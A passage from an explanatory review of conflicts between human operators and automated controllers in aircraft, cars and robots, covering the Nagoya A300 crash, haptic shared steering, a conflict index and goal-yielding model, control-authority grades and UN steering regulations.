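They propose a net that can represent uncertainty to cover such cases. When the autopilot signals a change of state, the pilot's token can then be in several possible places at once: the new state, the old state if the pilot missed the signal, or a third if the pilot misread it. The pilot's later actions help narrow the possibilities. If an action looks like an error, the model searches past signals for one that would make the action sensible if the pilot had missed it. For example, a pilot who tries to disconnect an autopilot that is already off has probably missed the disconnection.

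Pizziol developed this idea in his thesis as a way to detect conflicts in real time. It assumes that missed signals are more likely than slips and other errors. If a pilot presses the wrong button, the model could wrongly classify the error as a missed mode change.

Petri nets can also represent other kinds of disagreement. In *Toward a Petri Net Based Approach to Support Risk Analysis of Dissonances*, Vanderhaegen (2016) uses them to model the goals of drivers and on-board assistance systems and the conditions that activate each goal. He looks for situations in which opposite goals can be active, rather than for mode changes that the driver misses.

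### Newer checks

Other researchers have applied automatic checks to road vehicles. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) looks for places where a written specification is ambiguous or where the system fails to communicate its state to the driver. It reports 23 transitions that could behave differently in systems built to the same specification, and 52 that broke at least one of its rules for the interface. Designers can use these results to decide where to look for problems, but the counts don't show how many of the transitions would confuse a driver.

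More recent work has focused on making the model of the human less rigid. Cui (2024), in *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, represents a driver's belief about the gear as a set of values between 0 and 1 instead of a single token. The case study is a Fiat Chrysler gear lever, introduced in the mid-2010s, that returns to the centre after each movement. Drivers could lose track of how far they had shifted, and the company recalled more than 1.1 million vehicles.

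The lever moves between park, reverse, neutral and drive, in that order. In Cui's model, a driver who pushes it up once mostly registers one push (0.9) but also, to a lesser degree, two (0.2). The program simulates the car and the driver's belief together and reports when the gear the driver considers most likely is not the actual one. In one common result, the driver pushes up once from neutral and believes the car is in park when it is in reverse.

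The program took 25 seconds for 1,000 random sequences of ten steps. Unlike Rushby's search, it does not try every sequence, so it can miss a confusion that arises only in a rare one. The analyst also chooses the numbers for the driver's belief. Cui leaves to later work experiments with people to obtain these numbers, an exhaustive search, and applications in aviation. Kang (2024), one of Cui's advisers, describes a related project that aims to repair such designs as well as check them.

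*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) notes that formal work on people and automation has mostly relied on models of the human that are fixed or that describe how people ought to behave. Its method learns a simplified model of the human, uses it to work out a strategy for the automation, and tests the strategy in simulation against a fuller cognitive model. This reduces the guesswork in modeling the human, but the result can only be as realistic as the cognitive model.

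Designers can also start the analysis before they have a detailed model. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes a method in which analysts list each exchange between human and machine in an early diagram, match it with general kinds of failure, and trace the causes and effects. Its example is a fictional tool that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The tracing depends on the analysts' judgement, whereas a search for dead transitions always gives the same result for the same net.

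Some monitors run during flight. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with software that warns of a dangerous mode change before it happens, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how the developers proved that the monitors' code was a correct translation of their specification. These monitors check whether a mode is safe for the vehicle, so they would not detect a safe mode change that the operator had failed to notice.

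## Conflicts from contradictory goals

In Pizziol and colleagues' example of a goal conflict, an aircraft is at 4,000 feet. One agent's target altitude is 6,000 feet and the other's is 2,000. Suppose again that each agent commands a vertical speed of 1 foot per minute for every foot between the aircraft and that agent's target. The first then commands a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, and the second commands a descent at the same rate. If the aircraft responds to the average of the two commands, it stays at 4,000 feet.

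This conflict resembles the standoff between two agents who misjudge their altitude, but here both agents know their altitude. Neither a better altimeter nor knowing the other's target would change either agent's command. Making one agent respond more strongly doesn't resolve the conflict either. If the first agent responds twice as strongly as the second, the aircraft rises to about 4,667 feet and stops, short of the first agent's target of 6,000 feet.

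The agents therefore have to compromise, or one has to give way. Which is better depends on how much each loses by missing its target. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the target, stopping halfway produces half the total loss of giving one agent its target altitude. If the loss grows in proportion to the distance, every altitude between 2,000 and 6,000 feet gives the same total. If only reaching the target counts, stopping halfway satisfies neither agent. The agents could also take turns, by climbing first and descending later, provided neither needs to reach its target immediately.

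### The Nagoya accident

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600 from Taipei, crashed at Nagoya after its crew tried to land while the autopilot was set to climb. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission published the official account as *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

The first officer was flying the approach by hand and, at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggered a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The go-around lever on this aircraft is just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot's fingers move in the same direction to trigger it as to reduce thrust.

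The table follows the next 100 seconds. It gives the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, where a more negative number means more nose-up.

| Seconds after the lever | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go-around mode starts and thrust increases | −5.3° |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which adopt go-around mode | −5.3° |
| About 31 | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit | −12.3° |
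| 44 | The first officer disconnects both autopilots | −12.3° |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection raises thrust | −12.3° |
| 58 | The captain takes over | −12.3° |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and increases thrust | −12.3° |
| 86 | The aircraft peaks at about 1,730 feet, already stalled | −7.4° |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground | −7.4° |

When the autopilots came on, the first officer was already pushing the control column forward to get back down to the approach path. A strong enough push on this aircraft disconnects the autopilot from the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the stabiliser) and lets the pilot move them. But the autopilot keeps control of the stabiliser itself, so it responded to the push by trimming the nose up.

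At first the two inputs roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft resumed its descent. But the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of stabiliser movement has much more effect than a degree of elevator movement. By the time the stabiliser reached its limit, the elevators were at 8.5 degrees nose-down and the nose was still rising.

The cockpit recorder picked up three probable presses of the trim switch. The first officer may have been trying to reduce the force on the column, but the switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged. He then disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was, and he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The stall protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. After the captain took over, the nose eventually rose to more than 52 degrees above the horizon.

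### Goals and misunderstandings at Nagoya

The Nagoya crew's goal and the autopilots' goal contradicted each other for 31 seconds, from when the autopilots engaged until the first officer disconnected them. During that time the crew had information that the MD-88 captain lacked. The Nagoya captain had told the first officer about the lever within about five seconds, and pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Knowing the mode did not end the conflict, because the aircraft could not land and climb away at the same time.

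With better information, the crew could have ended the conflict by changing the autopilot's goal. To leave go-around mode with the autopilot engaged, a pilot had to select a new mode for steering left and right and another for climbing and descending. Pressing the land-mode button alone did nothing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission infers that the crew probably pressed only that button, and attributes this to a poor understanding of the automatic flight system. It also criticises Airbus's operating manual as unclear.

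The commission offers three possible reasons why the captain kept ordering the first officer to push, but could not determine which was right. He may not have realised that the autopilots were engaged. He may have known, but believed that the first officer had left go-around mode. Or he may have assumed from flying Boeing 747s that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot. Under the first two explanations, the crew did not know they were opposing an autopilot set to climb, so missing information would explain much more of the conflict than under the third.

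The clash itself is still a goal conflict, but differing information explains why it lasted so long and had such severe effects. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors, some of which concern information, such as the lack of a direct warning that the aircraft was out of trim.

The conflict had also ended well before the crash. Once the autopilots were off, they were no longer commanding a climb, but the crew still had to deal with a stabiliser setting they did not know about. When the captain gave up the landing 22 seconds later, he adopted the autopilots' earlier goal. That was no longer enough to prevent the crash, because adding thrust for a go-around pitched the badly trimmed aircraft up even further.

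Either goal would probably have been safe if pursued alone. The aircraft had levelled off about 5.5 kilometres from the runway, in good visibility. The autopilots could have flown the go-around if the crew had let go of the column, or the crew could have continued the approach with the autopilots off. But the design let the crew control the elevators while the autopilots controlled the stabiliser. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission describes this as allowing "two control inputs for two different objectives" in the same axis, with no warning to the pilot.

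Crews and automatic systems had worked against each other in similar ways in 1985, 1989 and 1991, each time leaving the stabiliser out of trim. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that, above 400 feet, would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. China Airlines planned to install it when its flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. According to the commission, the modification would have prevented the abnormal trim.

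The modification gives the pilot priority without a compromise, which suits a choice between landing and climbing away. Below 400 feet, however, a pilot who pushed against a go-around could still cause the autopilot to trim the nose up. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the autopilot disconnect at any altitude and in any mode. The Japanese investigators also wanted a warning when the stabiliser moved for a long time. Airbus had designed a sound for this but removed it from automatic flight during development, although British regulators had asked only that it sound less during automatic landings.

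### Leaving the lane on purpose

A driver and a lane-keeping system can have contradictory goals on an ordinary road. For example, the driver may pull out to overtake a tractor while the system steers towards the centre of the original lane. The car cannot both pass the tractor and stay in its lane. This differs from the roadworks example, in which the automation followed the wrong line, because here the driver and the system both locate the lane markings correctly.

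The conflict may last only a few seconds, but the driver has to hold the wheel against the system until it ends. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers repeatedly swerve into the opposite lane to overtake, while watching for oncoming traffic. It compares manual driving with two kinds of assistance. In one, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel throughout. In the other, the automation releases the wheel when the driver applies more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque.

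On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that threshold corresponds to only about 1 newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. A driver could therefore begin overtaking with almost no struggle. But the automation gradually returns once the driver's torque has stayed below the threshold for more than a second, and driving straight ahead in the opposite lane may need very little torque. If the automation were still set to follow the original lane, it would then begin to steer back towards the tractor.

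The system's goal also determines how often it opposes the driver. A system that steers for the centre of the lane opposes any driver who prefers another position, whereas one that only tries to avoid crossing the line leaves the driver some choice. *Design of Criticality-Based Haptic Steering Guidance for Human Like Adaptation* compares these approaches with 24 drivers. On a road 5 metres wide, guidance towards the centre used significantly more torque than guidance based on the time until the car would cross the edge of the lane. On a road 3 metres wide, which left little choice of position, both kinds made drivers apply more torque than in manual driving. Guidance based on crossing the line would still oppose a driver who meant to cross it.

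### Measuring opposing torques

Researchers have mostly measured steering conflicts during ordinary lane keeping, where the disagreements are smaller. The driver and the system both intend to follow the road, but the driver may cut a corner slightly or start turning earlier than the system. Their goals are still contradictory if each agent's goal is a precise path.

Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, tested whether such differences explained why guidance made drivers push harder. Adjusting the guidance to match each driver brought the system's target wheel angles closer to the driver's, but produced no "relevant reduction in steering torques". Differences in timing and in the car's position across the lane remained, and two agents that agree on how far to turn the wheel can still oppose each other if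 one starts turning first.

A later experiment was more successful. In *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) had 16 people aged 23 to 28 drive through curves at 24 metres per second (86 km/h) in a fixed simulator. The older controller predicted the car's deviation from the centre line 0.7 seconds ahead and applied torque to correct it. The new one followed a path based on how people drove, and added torque to help turn the wheel for the curve before any error appeared.

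Scholtens and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the driver and the controller applied torque in opposite directions. Conflicts occurred 2.3 times less often with the new controller than with the old one, and the drivers' average torque was 3.2 times lower. Their torque was also 2.8 times lower than in manual driving, where there is no controller to oppose, so the new controller must have been supplying some of the torque needed to turn the wheel. The driver's torque alone is therefore a poor measure of disagreement.

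Counting opposing torques also has a weakness, because a tiny one counts as much as a large one. Under the definition of conflict used for aircraft, a difference is a conflict only if it matters. Although there were far fewer conflicts with the new controller, the drivers did not rate it as significantly more useful or satisfying than the old one.

The path came from the average driving of the same 16 people on an earlier day, which probably made agreement more likely than it would be with other drivers. The test also included no deliberate lane departures, but the published settings suggest how the controllers would respond to one. If the car drove parallel to the controller's path but 2 metres to one side, the old controller would push back with about 0.32 newton-metres and the new one with about 0.15. The new controller would resist less, but would keep resisting for as long as the driver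 stayed off the path.

*Haptic steering support* (Huijsing, 2022) tested the same kind of early steering torque at different strengths in a simulator. Total torque conflict was 70 per cent lower at the highest setting than at the lowest, and acceptance rose with the strength of the support up to a setting of 1. More help does not necessarily mean more conflict, provided that the help is in the direction the driver wants. By contrast, making the wheel stiffer around the automation's chosen angle improves performance but produces high conflict, according to *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*.

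### Two controllers with different targets

A mathematical model can show how such a conflict settles when neither agent gives way. In *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) simulate a human and an automation jointly moving a point across a plane. Both have a target of 5 on one axis. On the other, which can be thought of as position across a road, the human's target is 0 and the automation's is 0.6.

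Each agent is an optimal controller, meaning that it minimises a weighted total of its distance from the target, its speed and its effort. For this kind of vehicle, the best rule is simple:

command = position gain × (target − position) − speed gain × speed

The human's position gain is 7.3 and the automation's is 5.2. The vehicle receives half of each command. When it comes to rest, the speed terms are zero and the two halves cancel out:

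0.5 × 7.3 × (0 − y) + 0.5 × 5.2 × (0.6 − y) = 0

y = (5.2 × 0.6) / (7.3 + 5.2) ≈ 0.25

The vehicle therefore stops at about 0.25, which is neither agent's target. The human keeps commanding about −1.8 and the automation about +1.8 for as long as neither changes target.

Varga and colleagues keep the shares equal, but the same equation shows what happens if they change.

| Human's share | Resting position | Human's command | Automation's command |
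|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.09 | −0.7 | 2.6 |

When control is blended, giving the human a larger share moves the vehicle closer to the human's target, but the vehicle reaches that target only if the automation's share is zero. Otherwise, the result is a compromise that neither agent has accepted.

### An index of conflict

To detect the standoff, Varga and colleagues compare the two commands. They measure opposition by the angle θ between them:

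opposition = ½ × (1 − cos θ)

This is 0 if the commands point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The second measure compares their sizes, H for the human and A for the automation:

effort mismatch = |H − A| / (H + A)

If one agent pushes three times as hard as the other, the mismatch is 0.5. In the standoff with equal shares, both commands have a size of 1.8, so the mismatch is 0, but the opposition is almost 1. A system that measured only the mismatch in effort would therefore detect no conflict.

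The researchers combine the measures into a score and convert the score into an index between 0 and 1. With their settings, and E standing for H² + A², the published formulas are:

score = 1/(E + 0.01) + 4 × opposition + 4 × effort mismatch

index = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

They also scale down the opposition when both commands are weak, so that small random differences don't count as serious disagreement. The index is about 0.98 for the standoff.

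The formula as printed can't produce the reported results. Every part of the score is positive or zero, so the index can't fall below 0.5. When both agents stop pushing, E approaches zero, the score rises to about 100 and the index approaches 1, indicating maximum conflict. Yet Varga and colleagues report that the index falls to zero as the conflict ends. A minus sign before the first term would produce that result and fit their stated reason for including the term, so the sign is probably missing.

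Even with the sign corrected, a middling index can mean either complete agreement or some conflict. If both agents push in the same direction with strong, equal force, the score is close to zero and the index is close to 0.5. The index approaches zero only when both agents have almost stopped pushing.

### Goal yielding

Varga and colleagues use the index to decide how quickly the automation should give up its goal. At each step, the automation moves its target towards the human's:

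new target = (1 − λ) × old target + λ × human's target

In the paper's simulation, the automation's target moves towards the human's, and the opposing commands fade. Here λ is 0.02 times the index, and the simulation takes 40 steps per second, so the gap between the targets halves about every 0.9 seconds when the index is near 1.

The problem with the index affects this result because agents that agree strongly still have an index of about 0.5, so the automation gives up its goal at half the maximum rate even when there is no opposition. With the corrected sign, the automation also almost stops yielding before the targets meet. A rough calculation that treats the vehicle as always at its resting point leaves a gap of a little under 0.1 after several seconds. That may be harmless in practice, but an index designed to detect conflict should not fall to zero while the goals still differ.

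This study models the human as a set of equations with a fixed target and gives the automation that exact target. A real driver does not tell the automation where the car should be, and may push harder, give up or change plans when the automation responds. Varga and colleagues acknowledge that the human's goal sometimes has to be estimated, and leave tests with people to future work.

De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*, with 12 people operating a machine remotely. Their guidance adapted to the paths each person had taken on earlier attempts, which reduced conflicts. Past behaviour can therefore substitute for a stated goal when a task is repeated. It is less useful for a one-off manoeuvre, such as leaving the lane to overtake a tractor.

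### What game theory adds

In the yielding model, the human's target never changes in response to the automation, whereas game theory allows both agents to adapt. Pizziol and colleagues suggest game theory for goal conflicts and cite Sarit Kraus's 1997 work on negotiation among software agents. Varga and colleagues refer to differential games, in which the agents act continuously on a moving system.

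The altitude example can be modeled as a small game between a climber, whose target is 6,000 feet, and a descender, whose target is 2,000 feet. The aircraft starts at 4,000 feet and settles 2,000 feet higher for each unit of net upward push. To calculate each agent's penalty, the distance between the aircraft's final altitude and the agent's target is measured in units of 2,000 feet and squared, then added to a tenth of the square of the agent's own push.

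| Outcome | Altitude | Climber's cost | Descender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both push as hard as is worthwhile | 4,000 ft | 11 | 11 |
| Both agree not to push | 4,000 ft | 1 | 1 |
| The climber gives in | About 2,200 ft | 3.6 | 0.1 |

In the first outcome, each agent pushes with a force of 10 units. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can reduce its cost by changing only its own push. Yet the aircraft is exactly where it would be if neither pushed, and each agent's cost is 11 times as high. If the climber gave in completely, its cost would be only a third of its cost in the standoff, but it could then reduce that cost further by pushing back.

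An agreement not to push is also fragile, because if the descender keeps to it, the climber can reduce its own cost from 1 to about 0.1 by breaking it. Two people might rely on trust or the threat of retaliation, but the designer of an autopilot can program it to keep the agreement. A fixed limit on the machine's push would also reduce the effort a person needs to oppose the machine. The designer still has to prevent the person from exploiting the limit when the machine's goal is safer.

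The result depends on the penalties assigned in the game. If the penalty for effort were high enough, neither agent would push very hard. Nobody knows exactly which penalties would represent a real pilot or driver, and they may change during an emergency. The Nagoya crew also didn't know what their pushing was doing to the stabiliser, so they could not have weighed its effects. A game can help a designer compare rules before an aircraft flies, but it does not predict well what a confused crew will do.

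### When yielding is the wrong answer

Yielding works well when the person has a sound reason based on information the machine lacks, as when a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pothole that the car can't detect. But the measures of opposition and effort would be the same if the driver were falling asleep with an arm pulling on the wheel. They show that the person and the machine are opposing each other, but not which goal is safer or whether the person has a goal at all.

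Varga and colleagues describe a case in which the automation should not yield. A person who has worked with a robot for a long time repeatedly makes the same mistake and steers the robot into an object, while the automation's path avoids the object. Their proposed mediator, the part of the system that weighs the two agents' inputs, would detect the repeated mistake and help prevent the collision. But the yielding rule in their simulation would detect strong opposition and move the automation's target towards the human's, and so towards the object.

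Guidance that learns from a person's earlier paths could have the same fault. If it copies a habitual mistake, it will conflict with the person less often without reducing the danger. Fewer conflicts are therefore not enough to show that a system has become safer.

A safer rule would first check whether pursuing the human's goal would be dangerous. Varga and colleagues cite earlier work on safe driving envelopes, in which the system intervenes only as far as needed to keep the vehicle within safe limits. In the overtaking example, the system could yield while the opposite lane was clear and resist if a lorry was approaching. The driver may not have seen the lorry, in which case a warning could end the conflict. If the driver has seen it and pulls out anyway, the goals contradict each other, and the designer has to decide whether the car may resist the driver's steering.

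## Who may take control from whom

Authority determines whether a car may resist its driver's steering. Tessier and Dehais treat control of a vehicle, or of one part of it, as a resource that one agent holds at a time. An agent can have one of three grades of authority over this resource.

### Access, pre-emptability and control guarantee

An agent with access can use the resource for its own goals, but has to wait while another agent is using it. An agent with pre-emptability can take the resource from whoever is controlling it, so it doesn't have to wait. An agent with a control guarantee can keep the resource once it has control, because the other agent can't take it back.

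Authority applies to a pair of agents, so an agent can have pre-emptability over one agent but not another. An uncrewed helicopter with onboard software, a ground operator and a safety pilot has three pairs, and its designers have to decide who can take control in each. When one agent in a pair gains authority, the other loses it. Tessier and Dehais represent the combinations for two agents, X and Y, as a Petri net with six states. Two of these states are the same as others with X and Y swapped, which leaves four kinds.

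| X's authority | Y's authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Each waits for the other to release control |
| Pre-emptability | Access | X can take control at any time, and Y has to wait |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take control from the other, without end |
| Pre-emptability | No access | X has a control guarantee, and Y is shut out |

The definition of a control guarantee doesn't quite match the last row of the diagram. Under the definition, X has a guarantee if Y can't pre-empt X, which is already true when Y has only access. In the last row, Y has no access, so Y can't use the resource even when X has left it idle. A driver with access, for example, would only have to wait for an emergency brake to finish before using the pedals.

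Tessier and Dehais call the first row cooperation and regard it as the only row without a potential conflict. But if the agent in control is a driver who has fallen asleep, the other agent may wait indefinitely. That meets their definition of a conflict, because the waiting agent can't reach its goal.

The scheme also works better when the human and the system take turns in control than when both control at once. When a driver and an automatic system turn the same steering wheel, neither has sole control, and their authority depends on how much force each can apply.

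### When both can pre-empt

Control can pass back and forth many times when a person and a machine can each take it from the other. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) measured this in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, with 13 people who guided a simulated robot through a disaster site. The robot could drive itself or follow the operator's joystick, and either the operator or the software could switch between these modes.

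The first version of the software compared the robot's speed with the speed a route planner would have chosen, and switched control if the difference became large. An operator who slowed down to look at something so seemed to be driving badly. The software would then take control, and the operator would take it back. Control switched about 28 times in an average run of 283 seconds, or about once every 10 seconds.

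The second version also used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was facing the screen, and inferred from the robot's movements where the operator was trying to go. It left control with an operator who was exploring, but took over from one who had looked away while the robot was moving. Average conflicts per run fell from 9.9 to 4.8, switches from 28 to 16, and collisions from 1.2 to 0.2. The experimenters noted a conflict whenever they believed one had occurred, so the counts depend on their judgement, but the participants' own reports of conflict fell by a similar amount.

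In the second version, both agents could still take control from each other, but the software now had better information about when to do so. This suggests that many of the earlier struggles were information conflicts.

A designer can also stop the cycle by changing the rule. Panagopoulos and colleagues mention an earlier system in which control changes hands only if one agent proposes the change and the other agrees. This prevents repeated overriding, but a distracted operator may not be able to agree. Alternatively, the rule could prevent either agent from taking control back for a few seconds after each switch. That would slow the cycle, but would also delay the correction of a mistaken takeover.

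### Rules in aircraft

A pilot can normally disconnect an autopilot at any time, but the autopilot can't reconnect itself. The pilot therefore has pre-emptability, while the autopilot has only access. Disconnecting the autopilot gives the pilot control of the aircraft but doesn't restore its earlier state. At Nagoya, after the crew took control, the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had left it.

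An autopilot can also release control without being asked, for instance by disconnecting above the maximum speed. If the pilot doesn't notice, nobody is flying the aircraft. Tessier and Dehais mention the possibility that no agent has authority any longer, but their diagram has no state for this case.

Flight-envelope protection reverses the usual priority. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) notes that Airbus designed its protections to stop a pilot who is flying by hand from stalling the aircraft. The pilot has control until the aircraft reaches the limits of the envelope, where the software takes priority.

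Fighters such as the F-16 carry automatic ground-collision avoidance. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. The pilot can override it, so both agents have pre-emptability. An endless struggle is unlikely because the system acts only at the last moment and only briefly. It also doesn't need a control guarantee to save a pilot who has lost consciousness, since an unconscious pilot can't override it.

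### Rules for steering assistance

For cars, the main international rule is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises. The original version took effect on 22 September 2024.

Under that version, the driver must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time. Any steering input by the driver overrides the automatic steering, and the effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. This is about fifty times the force that released the wheel in the overtaking simulator. A driver can manage it, but would feel noticeable resistance from a system near the limit. An amendment to UN Regulation No 79, an older UNECE steering rule, set the same limit for emergency steering.

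If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system's speed control stops and doesn't resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver also has priority, but the system resumes speed control automatically afterwards. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the driver has pre-emptability and the system has access, although the driver has to do more to restore that access after braking than after accelerating.

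The system must also act if the driver stops responding. Above 10 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, and strengthen the warning within another 3. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must start to bring the car to a safe stop within 10 seconds of the stronger warning. The whole sequence can take 18 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 500 metres. This is far too slow to prevent an imminent collision, so the car relies on a separate emergency brake for that.

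These rules are changing. Amendments to Regulation No 171 became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), they are meant to let the system start manoeuvres by itself and skip requests for the driver to hold the wheel.

In January 2026, a UN working party submitted further amendments for a vote planned for June. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records a reservation from Norway's representative, who feared that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the task force replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety faults in the last one. Norway's concern is directly relevant to authority because drivers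 with their hands off the wheel still have the right to override the system but need longer to do so.

### The case for final human authority

Tessier and Dehais write that a person must be able to take over partly because software can handle only the situations its designers prepared it for. A driver may see something the sensors have missed or the software can't interpret. An older edition of Regulation No 79, on EUR-Lex, gives the example of a driver overriding the steering to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

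The argument is strongest where the machine has a control guarantee. If a machine takes over by mistake, the person can take control back when the machine has only pre-emptability, but not when it has a guarantee. The mistake then continues until the software corrects itself, and nothing triggers a correction while the software is acting on a false reading. The 737 MAX crews could at least disconnect the electric trim, although doing so caused other problems.

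The driver's responsibility is another reason to let the driver override the system. UNECE makes the driver responsible throughout, even during a manoeuvre that the system starts, and it would be unfair to blame drivers for an action they had no power to stop.

Authority is of little use to someone who lacks the time or information to exercise it. Inagaki and Sheridan make this point about accidents in which the operator had only moments to react. They doubt it is wise to blame operators simply because they formally had full authority.

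### Drivers who respond late or not at all

The case for letting the machine take over rests on what happens when a warning fails. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a warning with automatic braking when the car in front slows sharply and the driver does nothing. For either to help, the computer has to detect both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning also needs the driver to respond:

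chance that a warning prevents the accident = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

chance that braking prevents the accident = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

Automatic braking is at least as likely as a warning to prevent an accident, and more likely whenever some drivers fail to respond. If the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of cases in which the driver fails to act, and 70 per cent of drivers respond in time, a warning prevents 66 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

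The computer can also detect a danger that isn't there. This is equally likely whether the computer warns the driver or brakes, but needless braking is worse than a needless warning because the car behind may hit the braking car. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this risk but don't weigh it against the benefit of braking, which depends on how rare real dangers are.

Suppose the computer checks 100,000 situations in which the driver isn't braking. Ten are dangerous, and the computer wrongly reports a danger in 0.1 per cent of the others.

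| Result | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 10 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Needless interventions | 99 | 99 |

Automatic braking prevents 2.8 more accidents than warnings do, but it replaces 99 needless warnings with 99 needless brakings. It is the better choice if the extra harm from a needless braking averages less than about 1/35 of the harm from an accident. If false detections were ten times as common, the limit would be about 1/350. The formulas therefore show that braking prevents more of the accidents it is meant for, but not that it is safer overall.

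Timing is a reason to let the computer brake rather than only warn the driver. The computer can reduce false detections by waiting to collect more information, but waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver needs time to hear it, understand it and act. Automatic braking needs less time, so it can wait longer.

### Drivers who do the wrong thing

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other example, a driver starts to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind. Here the machine would have to stop something the driver is doing. It could give a warning, or use "soft" protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver push through. It could also use "hard" protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while.

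Hard protection prevents the most accidents, because it doesn't depend on the driver giving up the manoeuvre. It also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it blocks a safe lane change and the driver can't override it. The computer is more likely to be wrong about lane changes than about braking. It can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake, but it has to infer early that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Drivers also differ in how small a gap they consider safe, so no single threshold will suit everyone.

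In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change. The computer never made a mistake in those experiments, so computer error can't explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people are more willing to accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

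A machine needs only pre-emptability to help a driver who does nothing, because the driver isn't opposing it. If the driver is doing the wrong thing, soft protection may not be enough to stop them, and hard protection amounts to a temporary control guarantee. Late or missing responses are therefore a good reason to let a machine take control, but a much weaker reason to stop the driver from taking it back.

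This assumes that a person who takes control back understands why the machine took it. An experiment with a ground robot shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### The robot that turned for home

Dehais, Causse and colleagues asked 13 members of the French defence staff at ISAE, who had all operated robots before, to guide a real robot from a closed room. Their screen showed a panoramic video at the top and the map, mission phase, mode and battery in smaller areas.

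The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot first drove itself to a search area and looked for a target, a striped metal panel with a short message on each side. The operator then took over with a joystick to read and compare the messages, which meant bringing the camera within 1.5 metres of the panel.

While the operator was doing this, an experimenter sent a false low-battery signal, which triggered a safety procedure that sent the robot back to base by the shortest route. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the mode display flashed "Supervised" twice, and the mission phase changed to "Back to Base".

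During training, the researchers had explained the three signs to the operators, told them to let the robot go home immediately, and had them practise the procedure once. Even so, 9 of the 13 kept trying to examine the target throughout the 50 seconds they had to detect the failure. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot started to roll away, and most of them took control again. All nine said afterwards that they had noticed neither the low battery nor the other changes. The other four quickly noticed the failure and let the robot go.

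| After the battery signal | Nine who kept driving | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 17 beats a minute | 3 beats a minute |

Tessier and Dehais describe this as a competition in which the operator and the robot could pre-empt each other. But the joystick rule suggests that the operator had priority. In supervised mode, any movement of the joystick gave the operator control until the operator released it. After the alarm, the robot gained control only when the operator let go, which is closer to access than to pre-emptability. The danger was that the operators could keep control until the battery ran down.

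### Attentional tunnelling

Attentional tunnelling is a focus on one task or display so narrow that the operator misses alarms and other information. The operator can miss warnings even on the screen they are looking at. Attentional tunnelling often accompanies perseveration, in which a person continues a task after it has stopped making sense. The two reinforce each other because the person misses the information that would show the task is pointless.

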